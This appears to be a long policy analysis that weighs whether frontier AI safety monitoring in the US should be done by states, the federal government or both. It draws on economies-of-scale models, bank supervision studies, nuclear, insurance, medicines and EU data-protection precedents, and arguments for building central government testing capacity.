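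Because one state's spending can benefit all the others, states left to themselves will probably spend too little. A 2005 model of regulation helps to show the size of the shortfall. In *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, Mulligan and Shleifer assume that every regulation has a fixed cost and that a government adopts it when the benefits exceed the total costs. If a regulation affects N people, and each adds a benefit b and a running cost c, the government adopts it when N(b − c) is greater than the fixed cost. A larger population meets this condition more easily.

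The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical $70 million programme. Suppose monitoring is worth $2 a year to each resident. The programme would then be worth $78 million to California, just enough to justify buying it. No other state has the 35 million people needed to justify the cost on its own. Yet the programme would be worth about $600 million to Americans outside California, and California's legislature would have no direct reason to count that benefit when setting the budget. It might therefore leave out a test that was worth far more to the country than it cost.

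If two states are both large enough to pay for the programme, each can still hope that the other will. Suppose the results are worth $90 million to each state and, for simplicity, cost nothing to use. A state that pays the full $70 million cost of the programme gains $20 million, while a state that waits for the other to pay gains $90 million. If both wait, neither gains anything. If they split the bill equally, each gains $55 million, but they must agree on the split and trust each other to keep paying.

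States also have a reason to wait for Washington. Joskow uses the term "sunk costs" for investments that are worth less in any other use. A set of tests for AI models fits this definition because no one will buy it once newer models make it obsolete. A state that built its own programme could lose most of its investment if the federal government started publishing similar results a year later.

Some evidence suggests that fixed costs and waiting affect how states regulate. Mulligan and Shleifer measured the length of statutes in 37 states and found that a state with twice the population had about 24% more law. Marginal Revolution's *Population predicts regulation* (2021), an economics blog post, reported a similar increase of 22% to 33%, and the same pattern among Australian states and Canadian provinces. It noted that fixed costs are only one possible explanation. Statute length is also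 a poor measure of monitoring, because a state can pass a long law without hiring anyone to carry it out.

Insurance is a closer comparison because American states supervise an industry that sells mostly across state lines. Grace and Phillips (2007), in *The Allocation of Governmental Regulatory Authority*, found economies of scale in this supervision. States with small insurance industries were less efficient at it and seemed to let the biggest-spending states regulate for them. This may be sensible if the big spenders do the job well, but they choose what to examine and may choose with their own companies in mind. Grace and Phillips also found that states with more profitable insurers exported more regulation, which may have created modest barriers for competitors.

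### How secrecy can prevent the saving

Small states have often saved money by copying larger ones. Mulligan and Shleifer studied the licensing of 37 occupations and found that the ten smallest states typically began about five years after the ten largest. The small states would have needed much longer than that to grow as large, which suggests that following was cheaper than going first. The same may be happening with AI laws. According to *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer and colleagues, California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

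Anyone can copy a public statute, but test results on unreleased models are often secret for good reason, since they may reveal a developer's trade secrets, a weakness that attackers could use, or part of a weapons test. In the model above, all four authorities receive the results. If only the federal government does, the country spends $70 million on monitoring and the other three authorities learn nothing from it. They must then buy the information again or go without it.

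States have little assurance that they will receive federal test results, so a state official cannot plan around those results when deciding whether to hire testers. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part. CAISI's announcement mentions a task force of experts from several agencies but does not mention state governments. The White House's testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

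A federal monitor could give cleared state officials the full report and everyone else only the main findings. How much a state needs depends on what it plans to do. A state that wants to warn hospitals about a new hacking ability may need only a short description and a date. A state attorney general who suspects that a company lied about a test would need the actual result, the method, and permission to use both in court. If H.R. 9363 passed with its limit on states' use of what developers tell CAISI, a state might receive a report at almost no cost and still have to gather its own evidence before it could act.

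### Where the model could mislead

The largest savings in the example come from assuming that every authority would otherwise buy the complete programme, which most states would not do. Suppose the three states would each spend only $5 million, perhaps to test how popular chatbots talk to children. Together with a full federal programme, the total would be $85 million. One shared programme costs $78 million when s is $2 million, so the saving falls from $202 million to $7 million. If s were $4 million, sharing would cost $86 million, which is $1 million more than separate monitoring. The states would also lose their chatbot tests unless the federal monitor agreed to run them.

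If the states would otherwise do nothing, sharing costs $8 million more than leaving the federal government to monitor alone. The extra money could still be well spent, since three states would learn things they otherwise would not. But sharing saves money only in comparison with three separate state programmes, which in this case nobody was going to build.

Costs are comparable only if the monitoring is of similar quality. One well-funded team might find dangers that four weaker ones would miss, because it could afford better specialists and longer tests. It might also make a mistake that no other team was in a position to catch. The formula cannot be used to weigh these possibilities, because it assumes every programme produces the same information.

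Joskow notes that the standard cost function also assumes efficient production, which a government monopoly may not achieve. In the example, the shared programme could cost up to $272 million before four separate ones became cheaper, so even a very wasteful central body would save money if the alternative were four full programmes. If the alternative were three small state programmes, the shared programme could go only $7 million over budget before they became cheaper.

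Competition might keep a monitor from being wasteful if a rival could easily take over. Economists have shown that even a monopolist must keep its price down when others can enter and leave the market freely, but this holds only if entry involves no sunk costs. A state that disliked CAISI's work would have to spend heavily on staff and tests before it could offer anything better, so its threat to compete would not be very convincing.

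The savings from size also have a limit. *Economies of Scale*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a plant becomes more efficient as it makes fuller use of specialised resources that it cannot buy in small pieces, but that beyond some size it can only grow by duplicating what it already has. Similarly, an agency with one nerve-agent specialist spends less per test as that person's time fills up, but the cost per test stops falling once it needs a second specialist. Because there are few frontier models, one national monitor is unlikely to reach this point by testing more models, although longer and harder tests could take it there.

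Coordination is probably the greater danger. Four authorities that share a monitor form six pairs, and fifty form 1,225. If each pair had to spend $100,000 settling its differences over what to test, the total would be $0.6 million for four authorities and $122.5 million for fifty. Nobody would design a system that required all these negotiations, and a central body could avoid most of the expense by setting the priorities itself. Some of the states' questions would then go unanswered.

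### Cheaper information and the power to decide

Even if one monitor is much cheaper than many, that does not mean one government should decide what to do with its findings. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that a limit on carbon monoxide that is worth its cost in downtown Denver may be wasteful in Montana. The two places could still use the same kind of instrument and send samples to the same laboratory.

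AI gives states similar room to differ. Suppose two states rely on the same test, which finds that a chatbot gives harmful medical advice in 2% of conversations. One state might ban it from clinics, while the other, which has few doctors, might decide that the benefits to patients outweigh the risk. Cato also cites the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt individually, to show that governments can benefit from shared work without giving up their authority.

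However, whoever runs the monitor also influences states' decisions, because they choose which dangers to test for, and a state cannot easily act on a danger that nobody has measured. If a central monitor spends its whole budget on weapons and hacking, a state concerned about harm to children will have the authority to act but little evidence. Giving the state a right to propose tests, or a small testing budget of its own, would help.

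The good arguments for making some decisions nationally don't depend on the cost of monitoring. Carbon monoxide mostly stays near the traffic that produces it, but if a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) in a state that permits this, people everywhere can download it. That spillover could justify a federal decision even if monitoring were free and every state had an excellent laboratory.

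## What other regulated industries show about scale

Nobody has measured how the cost of monitoring frontier AI changes when one body does more of it. Regulators in other industries have divided similar work between central and local authorities for decades, and American bank supervisors kept records detailed enough for economists to study. Those records cover both how much work supervision takes and how strict supervisors are. The two are easy to confuse because a supervisor may cost less simply by being more lenient.

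### How many hours a bank needs

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) studied the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors recorded each week from 1998 to 2014. The data cover about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $1 billion in assets. On average, each company took about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, or roughly three-quarters of one supervisor's working time.

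Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison of hours with bank failures can make supervision look as if it causes trouble. To avoid this, Eisenbach and colleagues looked for differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own health. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its Federal Reserve district need more, and a bank that is among the largest in its district gets more attention than an equally large bank elsewhere. Small, healthy banks also get most of their supervision in years when an examination is due.

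In their model, the supervisory hours needed to keep a bank of a given riskiness at a given probability of distress are proportional to A^α, where A is the bank's assets. Supervision has economies of scale if α is below 1. They estimated α at 0.60 when distress meant only failure, and at 0.52 when it also included the two worst supervisory ratings. When distress meant a very low return on assets, the estimate was 0.76, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

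If α is 0.6, a bank twice as large needs about 52% more hours to supervise to the same standard (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), and one large bank needs about a quarter fewer hours than two banks half its size. Yet the hours supervisors spent rose almost in proportion to a bank's size. Eisenbach and colleagues concluded that supervisors examined large banks more intensively because their failure would do more damage. Supervisors used the hours saved through economies of scale to hold large banks to a higher standard.

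Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that a bank twice the size of another received 62% more supervisory hours. Slides from the New York Fed give the underlying coefficient as 0.62, which works out to about 54% more hours for a doubling in size. This coefficient and the later figure of 0.6 don't confirm each other, because the first describes the hours supervisors spent and the second describes the hours they would have needed to get the same result.

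If AI is like banking, a monitor would need less time for one large developer than for two developers each half its size. This doesn't settle whether many governments should share a monitor, because the study compared banks of different sizes, not different numbers of supervisors.

Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts hires its own supervisors, who do about 95% of the work on the district's banks. Eisenbach and colleagues also simulated a central allocation that moved hours from districts with time to spare to districts that were overstretched. This reduced banks' average probability of distress, but by far less than hiring more supervisors would have done. If the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with the supervisory staff it had in 2014, distress from 2007 to 2013 would have been about 10% lower.

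The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by roughly 50% after the financial crisis, but the size and riskiness of the banks it supervised grew faster. By the study's measure, supervisors' time was over 50% scarcer in 2009 than in 2006, and the shortage did not fully ease until 2014. A government that waits for an AI emergency before hiring testers may face a similar shortage, whether or not it centralizes them.

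The simulation probably understates what centralisation could save in AI. The twelve districts already worked under one board, with the same rules and rating system, so the simulation only moved staff around. State AI monitors that each bought their own tests and secure facilities would have much more duplication to remove.

After 2008, supervisory hours at banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose by roughly 90%, while hours at smaller banks fell by more than 20%. This lowered risk at large banks but raised it at small ones, and average risk across all banks went up. The shift may still have been sensible, since a large bank's failure can bring down others. A central AI monitor would face a similar tradeoff if focusing on the largest developers left it little time for a small company with a dangerous biology model.

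### Who is stricter

*The architecture of supervision* (2019), a working paper from the European Central Bank, describes the trade-off between central and local supervision. A large central supervisor can benefit from economies of scale and scope and see the whole banking sector at once. It may also lack the specialised knowledge of local supervisors and be further from the banks it supervises, though that distance can make it easier to give a bank bad news.

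American bank examinations provide a good test of this. Under rules that followed a 1994 act of Congress, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both give the bank a score from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the scores each bank received from the two kinds of examiner between 1996 and 2010. The turns followed the calendar, so differences in the banks' health should not explain the results.

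Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, 69% of the downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, and 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect on lending growth.

The federal examiners were stricter, but that doesn't prove they were right. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state scores was larger in states where more banks failed, and that it helped predict which banks would get into serious trouble. They acknowledged that this didn't prove leniency caused the failures, since weak banks and lenient examiners might have a common cause. The abstract of the 2013 version said that the inconsistency harmed the effectiveness of regulation, but the abstract of the version published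 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) said only that it "may" do so.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected to an early draft of the study, arguing that state and federal examiners regularly shared findings and often took part in each other's examinations, so one side rarely determined a score alone. It also rejected the assumption that a harsher score must be correct. CSBS had an interest in defending its members and could not check the confidential ratings. But if examiners did influence each other, their scores would normally become more alike, so this would not easily explain why federal scores were consistently harsher.

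CSBS made a stronger point about the limits of the sample. The rotating banks were mostly small, and the largest banks, which needed the biggest rescues in 2008, had federal supervisors. For example, Citigroup still had a middling score of 3 for liquidity when its federal regulator was close to shutting its national banks for lack of funds. Federal examiners who are strict with a small-town bank may be less strict with a company the government can't let fail. Frontier AI developers look more like Citigroup in this respect.

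Other researchers still use the difference between examiners. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), for instance, treats state examiners' leniency as an established fact and bases its method on it. This suggests that researchers accept the finding, but the paper does not retest it.

The reasons for the leniency also matter for AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak, and a one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment was associated with a roughly 50% wider gap between state and federal examiners. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the budget per dollar of bank assets made no systematic difference. The study found no support for the idea that corruption explained the leniency.

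If AI follows the same pattern, a state that depends on a developer for jobs and taxes may hesitate to publish a bad result during a downturn. Hiring more people may not help if they lack training. A central body also cares about the economy, but one company usually makes up a smaller part of a national economy than of a state's.

Before the rotation began, federal and state examiners both examined many of these banks every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks before and after the change with similar banks that had only federal supervisors. The rotating banks' expenses fell relative to the others, but their scores became more generous. Letting one examiner accept another's work saved money but reduced the stricter examiner's influence. States that agreed to rely on each other's AI tests would also risk weaker standards unless they agreed on how thorough a test must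 be.

### Reactors, insurers and medicines

Banking has unusually good data, and three other industries have a longer record of how governments can divide the work. That record doesn't show how much the division saves, because no country has regulated the same industry with and without it at the same time.

American nuclear regulation separates a few very complex sites from many simpler ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects the country's power reactors, which number fewer than a hundred. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility and runs its own incident response programme. Few states could maintain that expertise for the handful of reactors inside their borders.

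Radioactive materials are also common in hospitals, factories and laboratories, which use them to treat cancer or check welds. Since 1959, federal law has allowed the national regulator to hand over much of the oversight of these materials to states that sign an agreement. About 40 "Agreement States" now license and inspect the users. The NRC first checks that a state's programme is adequate and compatible with federal rules. It then reviews the programme periodically and can take back oversight if the state does it badly.

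This is a useful model for AI because it divides the work by the expertise each task requires. Training a frontier model is like running a reactor, because few organisations do it and outsiders need specialised knowledge to examine it. A hospital's use of a chatbot is more like its use of a radiation source, which a state inspector can check on site. But a developer can change the model behind the chatbot overnight, while a radiation source changes only through predictable decay. The inspector would therefore need up-to-date information from whoever monitors the developer.

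American states regulate insurance, a role Congress confirmed in 1945, but they centralise the services they need to do it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which the state regulators run, maintains a common database of insurers' financial reports and an electronic system for filing rates and policy forms. It also assesses the bonds and other investments that insurers hold. Fees from insurers pay for much of this.

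The association also accredits state insurance departments. The state where an insurer is based usually takes the lead in examining its finances, and other states can rely on the results if that state is accredited. Accreditation makes them less likely to rely on a weak regulator, although reviewers from other states may be reluctant to fail a colleague. States could rely on each other's AI tests in the same way and keep their power to act on the results. They would find it harder to agree on the contents of a shared database, because AI developers have no equivalent of the common accounting rules under which insurers report assets and claims in dollars.

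The European Union centralises the assessment of many new medicines but relies on national experts to do the work. A company applies once to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose scientific committee has members from every EU country. The committee normally chooses two members to lead the assessment, and each works with specialists from a national medicines regulator. After the committee gives its opinion, the European Commission decides whether to authorise the medicine throughout the EU. National governments still decide whether their health systems will pay for it.

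The EMA therefore doesn't have to employ a permanent specialist in every disease. Two assessment teams cost more than one, but they give the committee a second reading of evidence that one team might misjudge. After approval, national regulators collect reports of side effects and send them to a common European database. A rare reaction that looks like chance in one country may become clear when all 27 countries combine their reports.

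Medicines resemble frontier models in that national regulators assessing them separately would each study the same product and much of the same evidence. An AI monitor could copy the European Medicines Agency's use of national experts and a shared incident database. But the agency can require companies to submit clinical trial data, and its assessors broadly agree on how a trial should measure benefit and harm. An expert committee on AI would first have to agree on which tests to accept as evidence.

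### One country leading for a continent

European data protection shows the risks of relying on one country's regulator to oversee companies that operate across the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most major cases against them. Regulators in other affected countries can object to its draft decisions, and if they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, settles the dispute.

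The arrangement saves companies from facing 27 separate investigations, but cases have been slow. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and didn't issue a final decision until September 2021. It had proposed a fine of at most €50 million. After other regulators objected, the board told it to reconsider, and the fine rose to €225 million. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Its draft decision had included no fine, but the board intervened again.

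One problem was the Irish regulator's budget, which rose from about €12 million in 2018 to about €26 million in 2023 but had to cover investigations of several of the world's richest companies as well as ordinary Irish complaints. Most of the people this work protected lived outside Ireland, so the Irish government, which paid for it, had less reason to fund it fully. Ireland also depends on these companies for jobs and tax revenue, much as American states depend on local banks.

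These two cases show that naming a lead authority isn't enough to make it a well-funded central one. They don't prove that the Irish regulator was lenient because of Ireland's economy, since the law was new, the companies fought hard, and the right to object added time. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. If other states agreed to let California monitor those companies for everyone, California would be in Ireland's position unless those states also shared the cost and could challenge its findings.

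### When Congress has displaced state law

American supporters of a single AI rulebook often point to industries such as aviation, where federal law displaced state rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins examined how Congress made such decisions for past technologies and found three common reasons: conflicting state laws threatened to divide a national industry, one state was about to set policy for all the others, or the work needed expertise that the federal government was best placed to provide. The table also draws on *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, for electricity and for the powers states kept over aviation.

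| Industry | What led Congress to act | What federal law took over | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1935 | Courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales | Interstate transmission and wholesale sales | Retail sales and transmission within a state |
| Car emissions, 1967 | New York and Pennsylvania were considering rules like California's | Emission standards for new cars | California could seek a waiver to set its own standards |
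| Airlines, 1978 | Congress wanted more competition | Rates, routes and services, which states could no longer regulate | Airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage, among others |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Many states were considering their own labels | The content of labels | Enforcement of the federal rules |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's labelling law took effect and other states had similar bills | Labelling requirements | No labelling requirements of their own |

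Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that differences among state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. The industry must also form a national market in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. They think the development of general-purpose AI models meets this condition better than most uses of AI do, because developing a model has high upfront costs and serving each additional customer costs relatively little.

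A national market alone did not lead food and car manufacturers to seek federal standards. Food production was already a national industry when manufacturers began to ask for federal labels, and they did so because many states were considering their own. Car makers opposed California's emission limits, then argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only when other states threatened to follow. Even then, Congress let California set its own standards, and the industry adapted to having two.

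Insurance is a stronger counterexample because Congress left a largely national industry to the states. Fu and Phillips-Robins mostly chose cases in which Congress eventually acted, so their study can't show how often a national market leads to federal control. The study is better evidence of what Congress does once it acts. When Congress has removed state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule, and it has rarely taken over a whole policy area.

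Bullock makes a similar point about timing. Electricity began as a local business because early power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers. Cities regulated it first, states took over from 1907, and Congress acted once power crossed state lines. Nobody in the 1880s could have correctly divided authority between local, state and federal governments. He thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, but he wants Congress to displace narrow categories of state law only after it has chosen a federal policy.

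In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared conflict between state AI laws had not occurred. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted rules for frontier developers, which brings AI closer to the point at which Congress has acted before. But these laws are similar, and similar reporting rules burden developers less than contradictory ones.

None of this shows that monitoring would be cheaper if Congress displaced state law. The argument about national markets concerns economies of scale for companies, which can make one product for the whole country, rather than for the monitor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer parallel to a shared monitor, since it employs thousands of scientists whom fifty state agencies would struggle to replace. But Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single regulator can delay useful products, and critics have made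 this complaint about both the FDA and the NRC.

Food labels also show that Congress can set one national rule and leave some of the enforcement to the states. States could not change the federal label, but their inspectors could check whether a company was using it. A federal AI law could similarly set one format for safety reports and let states receive copies and investigate false reporting.

### Why AI is a difficult fit

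The bank studies depend on having many cases. Agarwal and colleagues could compare federal and state examiners because both had scored the same banks repeatedly for 15 years. With only a few frontier developers, a similar study of AI monitors would have too few cases to show whether a good result came from a lenient tester or a safe company. Bank supervisors can also divide thousands of banks among themselves, so they duplicate less of each other's work than separate AI monitors would.

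AI also changes faster than banks or reactors. A bank examination every 12 or 18 months is useful because a bank's loans change gradually, and a reactor can run for decades with the same basic design. AI models nearly saturated METR's rebuilt collection of tasks within months. A monitor that examined AI only every 12 or 18 months could miss whole generations of models. Committees of national experts and formal rights to object, which suit medicines and privacy cases, might take longer than a model stays on the market. A central body would be faster only if it were allowed to act without consulting everyone first.

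The largest gap is in measurement. Bank supervisors argue about whether a bank should have scored a 2 or a 3, but they can later see which banks failed. Eisenbach and colleagues needed those outcomes to calculate how many hours of supervision would achieve the same level of safety at banks of different sizes. AI monitors have no comparable record of catastrophic failures and no settled scale for judging whether two models are equally safe. They know what a test costs and how many governments use it, but they can't yet measure how much an extra hour of testing improves safety. Nobody can therefore calculate an AI equivalent of the 0.6 that economists found for banks.

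## The argument for building capacity in central government

The best argument for a central monitor is that a government may one day have to act quickly on a dangerous AI system, and it will act badly if it only starts looking for experts that day. This argument holds regardless of how much money a central monitor would save. Winter and Bullock (2026) make it most fully in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend very large sums on being able to regulate well later. They call the strategy "radical optionality" because it keeps as many choices open as possible.

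The argument has five steps, which come from several authors:

1. Governments may have to intervene seriously in AI development. Winter and Bullock assume a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They think a technology with such obvious military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
2. Intervening well takes technical expertise, classified information and skill in writing rules. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, stressed expertise and intelligence. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, added rulemaking.
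3. Central government has these things or can best acquire them. Bullock claims that the federal government has "orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity" than the states. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a House subcommittee that threats to national security place frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority (Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*).
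4. Building this capacity takes years, according to Winter and Bullock.
5. Governments should therefore start before they know they will need it.

### Whether governments will need to intervene

The US government has already intervened once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that the government seemed surprised, relied on powers that Congress had designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the order.

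This episode fits Winter and Bullock's prediction that an unprepared government will intervene clumsily. But ignorance may not have been the main problem. Transformer reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, seems to have tested the model days before the order, and that its findings had little influence on the decision. A larger testing staff would not have helped if decision-makers didn't heed its findings.

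Some libertarians don't want the government to acquire this capacity at all. They worry that regulators who have new powers may imagine problems to use them on. Winter and Bullock, who describe this objection, reply that elected officials can supervise the regulators and that a well-informed government has less reason to overreact. They also left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use those powers against its opponents. Their reply works better for monitoring than for rulemaking, since a team that can only test models can't order a company to withdraw one. Monitoring can still do harm if politicians suppress or distort the results. CAISI staff now report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that this will happen, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

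### Which tasks need secrets

Some tests require classified knowledge. A tester who knows nothing about real weapon designs can't tell whether a model has described one correctly. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to assess whether its models create nuclear risks (Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*). Winter and Bullock add that federal agencies know what foreign governments are trying to steal and have decades of experience protecting secrets from them.

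Much other monitoring does not require secret intelligence. A state official can check whether a company published its safety report on time, read an incident report, or test how a released chatbot answers a suicidal teenager. The official may need confidential company records to decide whether the company followed its own safety framework, but not intelligence.

Ball and Rozenshtein worried mainly about legislators. They asked how California's lawmakers, without access to intelligence, could weigh safety against damage to an industry that matters in competition with other countries. That is a fair question about a law that could keep a model off the market, but it applies much less to a law that requires a company to report what happened. The federal government can also give state officials security clearances, as it has in other fields. It would still control who got a clearance and what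 they saw, so a state that relied on this arrangement would depend on federal goodwill.

### Writing the rules

Bullock's best example of the value of rulemaking is an Illinois law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to be competent, but it gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. Because the companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding, with only the risk of a lawsuit to stop them. A federal agency with the power to license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards could prevent this.

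But the Illinois legislature could have given one of its own agencies the same powers. Bullock thinks the deeper problem is that Illinois can't run a complicated technical programme for companies based elsewhere. He may well be right, but his "orders of magnitude" is an impression, since he doesn't compare staff, budgets or past performance.

Rulemaking helps monitoring most directly when the rules determine what companies must disclose. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a short, general account of how it manages risk. He sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. An agency authorized to set a minimum standard of quality for these documents would learn more from each of them without running more tests.

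### What Washington has and what it could have

Bullock compares the whole federal government with whole state governments, and by that measure the federal government clearly has more of nearly everything. It has weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and thousands of people who write regulations. But few of those people know how to test an AI model. CAISI has staff who do, but they don't write regulations, and its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026.

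The federal government has even given up some capacity. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and gave it 120 days to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. SB 53 already requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California.

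Much of the federal government's capacity to monitor AI is therefore potential. The argument for building that capacity still holds, but the government's size isn't enough. Someone also has to turn its weapons scientists, rule-writers and money into a working AI monitor, and keep it working when the presidency changes hands. Bullock admits that the Commerce Department might not try very hard, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still supports passing a law to establish the powers, so that a more willing administration could use them later.

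Pay doesn't give the federal government much of an advantage either. In 2024 Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could recruit the people it needed with a $60 billion budget deficit and state pay scales. But according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay tops out at around $250,000 and federal hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock say private companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments in both the United States and the European Union.

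The scarcity of experts is a better reason to concentrate them. Suppose only 60 people in the country could test frontier models and would accept a government salary. One national body could put 20 of them on biology, 20 on cyberattacks and 20 on loss of control. Ten state agencies would have six people each, or two for each danger, so one resignation would halve a team.

### California's advantages

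California is different from Illinois because most of the country's frontier developers are there. Former employees who would never move to Washington might work for the state. The people most likely to notice a danger inside a company also mostly live in California, and Winter and Bullock note that the state's law protects them from retaliation if they report violations of the law. Bullock warns that practical and constitutional limits may stop a New York agency from closely regulating companies based in California. California would have fewer such problems regulating them.

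A federal monitor could gain some of the benefits of California's location by opening an office in San Francisco. It would also depend less than California does on the developers for jobs and taxes, which matters if AI monitors behave like the state bank examiners who became more lenient when unemployment rose. California is a useful source of people and information, but it would be a poor choice as the country's only monitor.

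### How early to start

Winter and Bullock say the slow parts of building capacity are recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and information sharing, and designing flexible legal powers. They don't give examples of how long each one took elsewhere. Bank supervision provides some evidence that staffing is slow, since the Federal Reserve's shortage of supervisors after the financial crisis did not fully ease until 2014. Passing new legal powers can also be slow, and Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

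The case for starting early is weaker for tests, which go out of date. Most tests bought in 2026 for an emergency in 2030 would probably be useless by then. Staff, secure buildings, legal powers and agreements with developers last longer. But staff keep their expertise only by working on new models, so a government can't hire a team and leave it idle until a crisis.

### How much to spend

Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital that governments should devote to this preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of some good effect would justify a measure "a thousand times over". In a shorter version of the essay, Bullock (2026) wrote that the case is overwhelming if there is "even a small chance" that the predictions about advanced AI are right.

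The arithmetic depends on how much good the measure does when it works. If a measure costs C, has a probability p of working and is worth B when it does, it is worth funding when pB is greater than C. With p at 5%, "a thousand times over" means B is 20,000 times C, or $2 trillion for a $100 million programme. Preventing a severe pandemic could be worth that much, but "some positive impact" might be worth far less.

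A programme can also be well worth its cost without being worth expanding. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a year's monitoring could reduce the chance of it by at most one percentage point. Suppose too that spending x million dollars achieves a reduction of

0.01 × (1 − e^(−x/200)).

The numbers in this example are invented. The first dollar spent on monitoring brings an expected benefit of $500, and each further dollar brings less than the one before. Once spending reaches about $1.2 billion a year, the next dollar brings only one dollar of benefit, and a government should stop there. If the disaster that monitoring is meant to prevent would cost ten times as much, the stopping point rises only to about $1.7 billion. A different curve would give different figures, but spending should still stop where another dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. On these assumptions,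 the United States should spend far more on monitoring than CAISI's $10 million a year, but not an unlimited amount.

Winter and Bullock limit their claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and there may be too few of these to use all the money. They also reject an argument similar to their own, made by scholars who say that even a tiny chance of human extinction justifies strict limits on AI because the loss would be infinite. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits of AI might be just as large, and that AI could prevent other catastrophes. They would say their own case is different because it risks only taxpayers' money, while strict limits risk progress. That distinction is reasonable as long as the new capacity does not interfere with innovation. If there were also a 5% chance that the capacity would lead to an equally damaging mistake, the expected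 benefit would disappear.

### Central capacity without exclusive authority

None of this requires keeping the states out. A federal laboratory would be just as well equipped if California also read incident reports. To conclude that states should stop monitoring, or should have no authority over AI development at all, someone has to defend several further claims:

- State action does more harm outside the state than good.
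- The whole country should decide how much risk to accept.
- A federal programme will replace what the states do, or Congress has deliberately decided that nobody should do it.
- Courts can separate laws about building models from laws about using them.

#### Harm to people in other states

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier argues that a state's rules on training a model affect everyone who uses it. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California require pork producers to treat pigs differently, but a producer can build separate pens for the Californian market. By contrast, Frazier writes that training a second frontier model to satisfy one state would be "a billion dollar undertaking". Developers would have a serious problem if California required something in training that Colorado prohibited.

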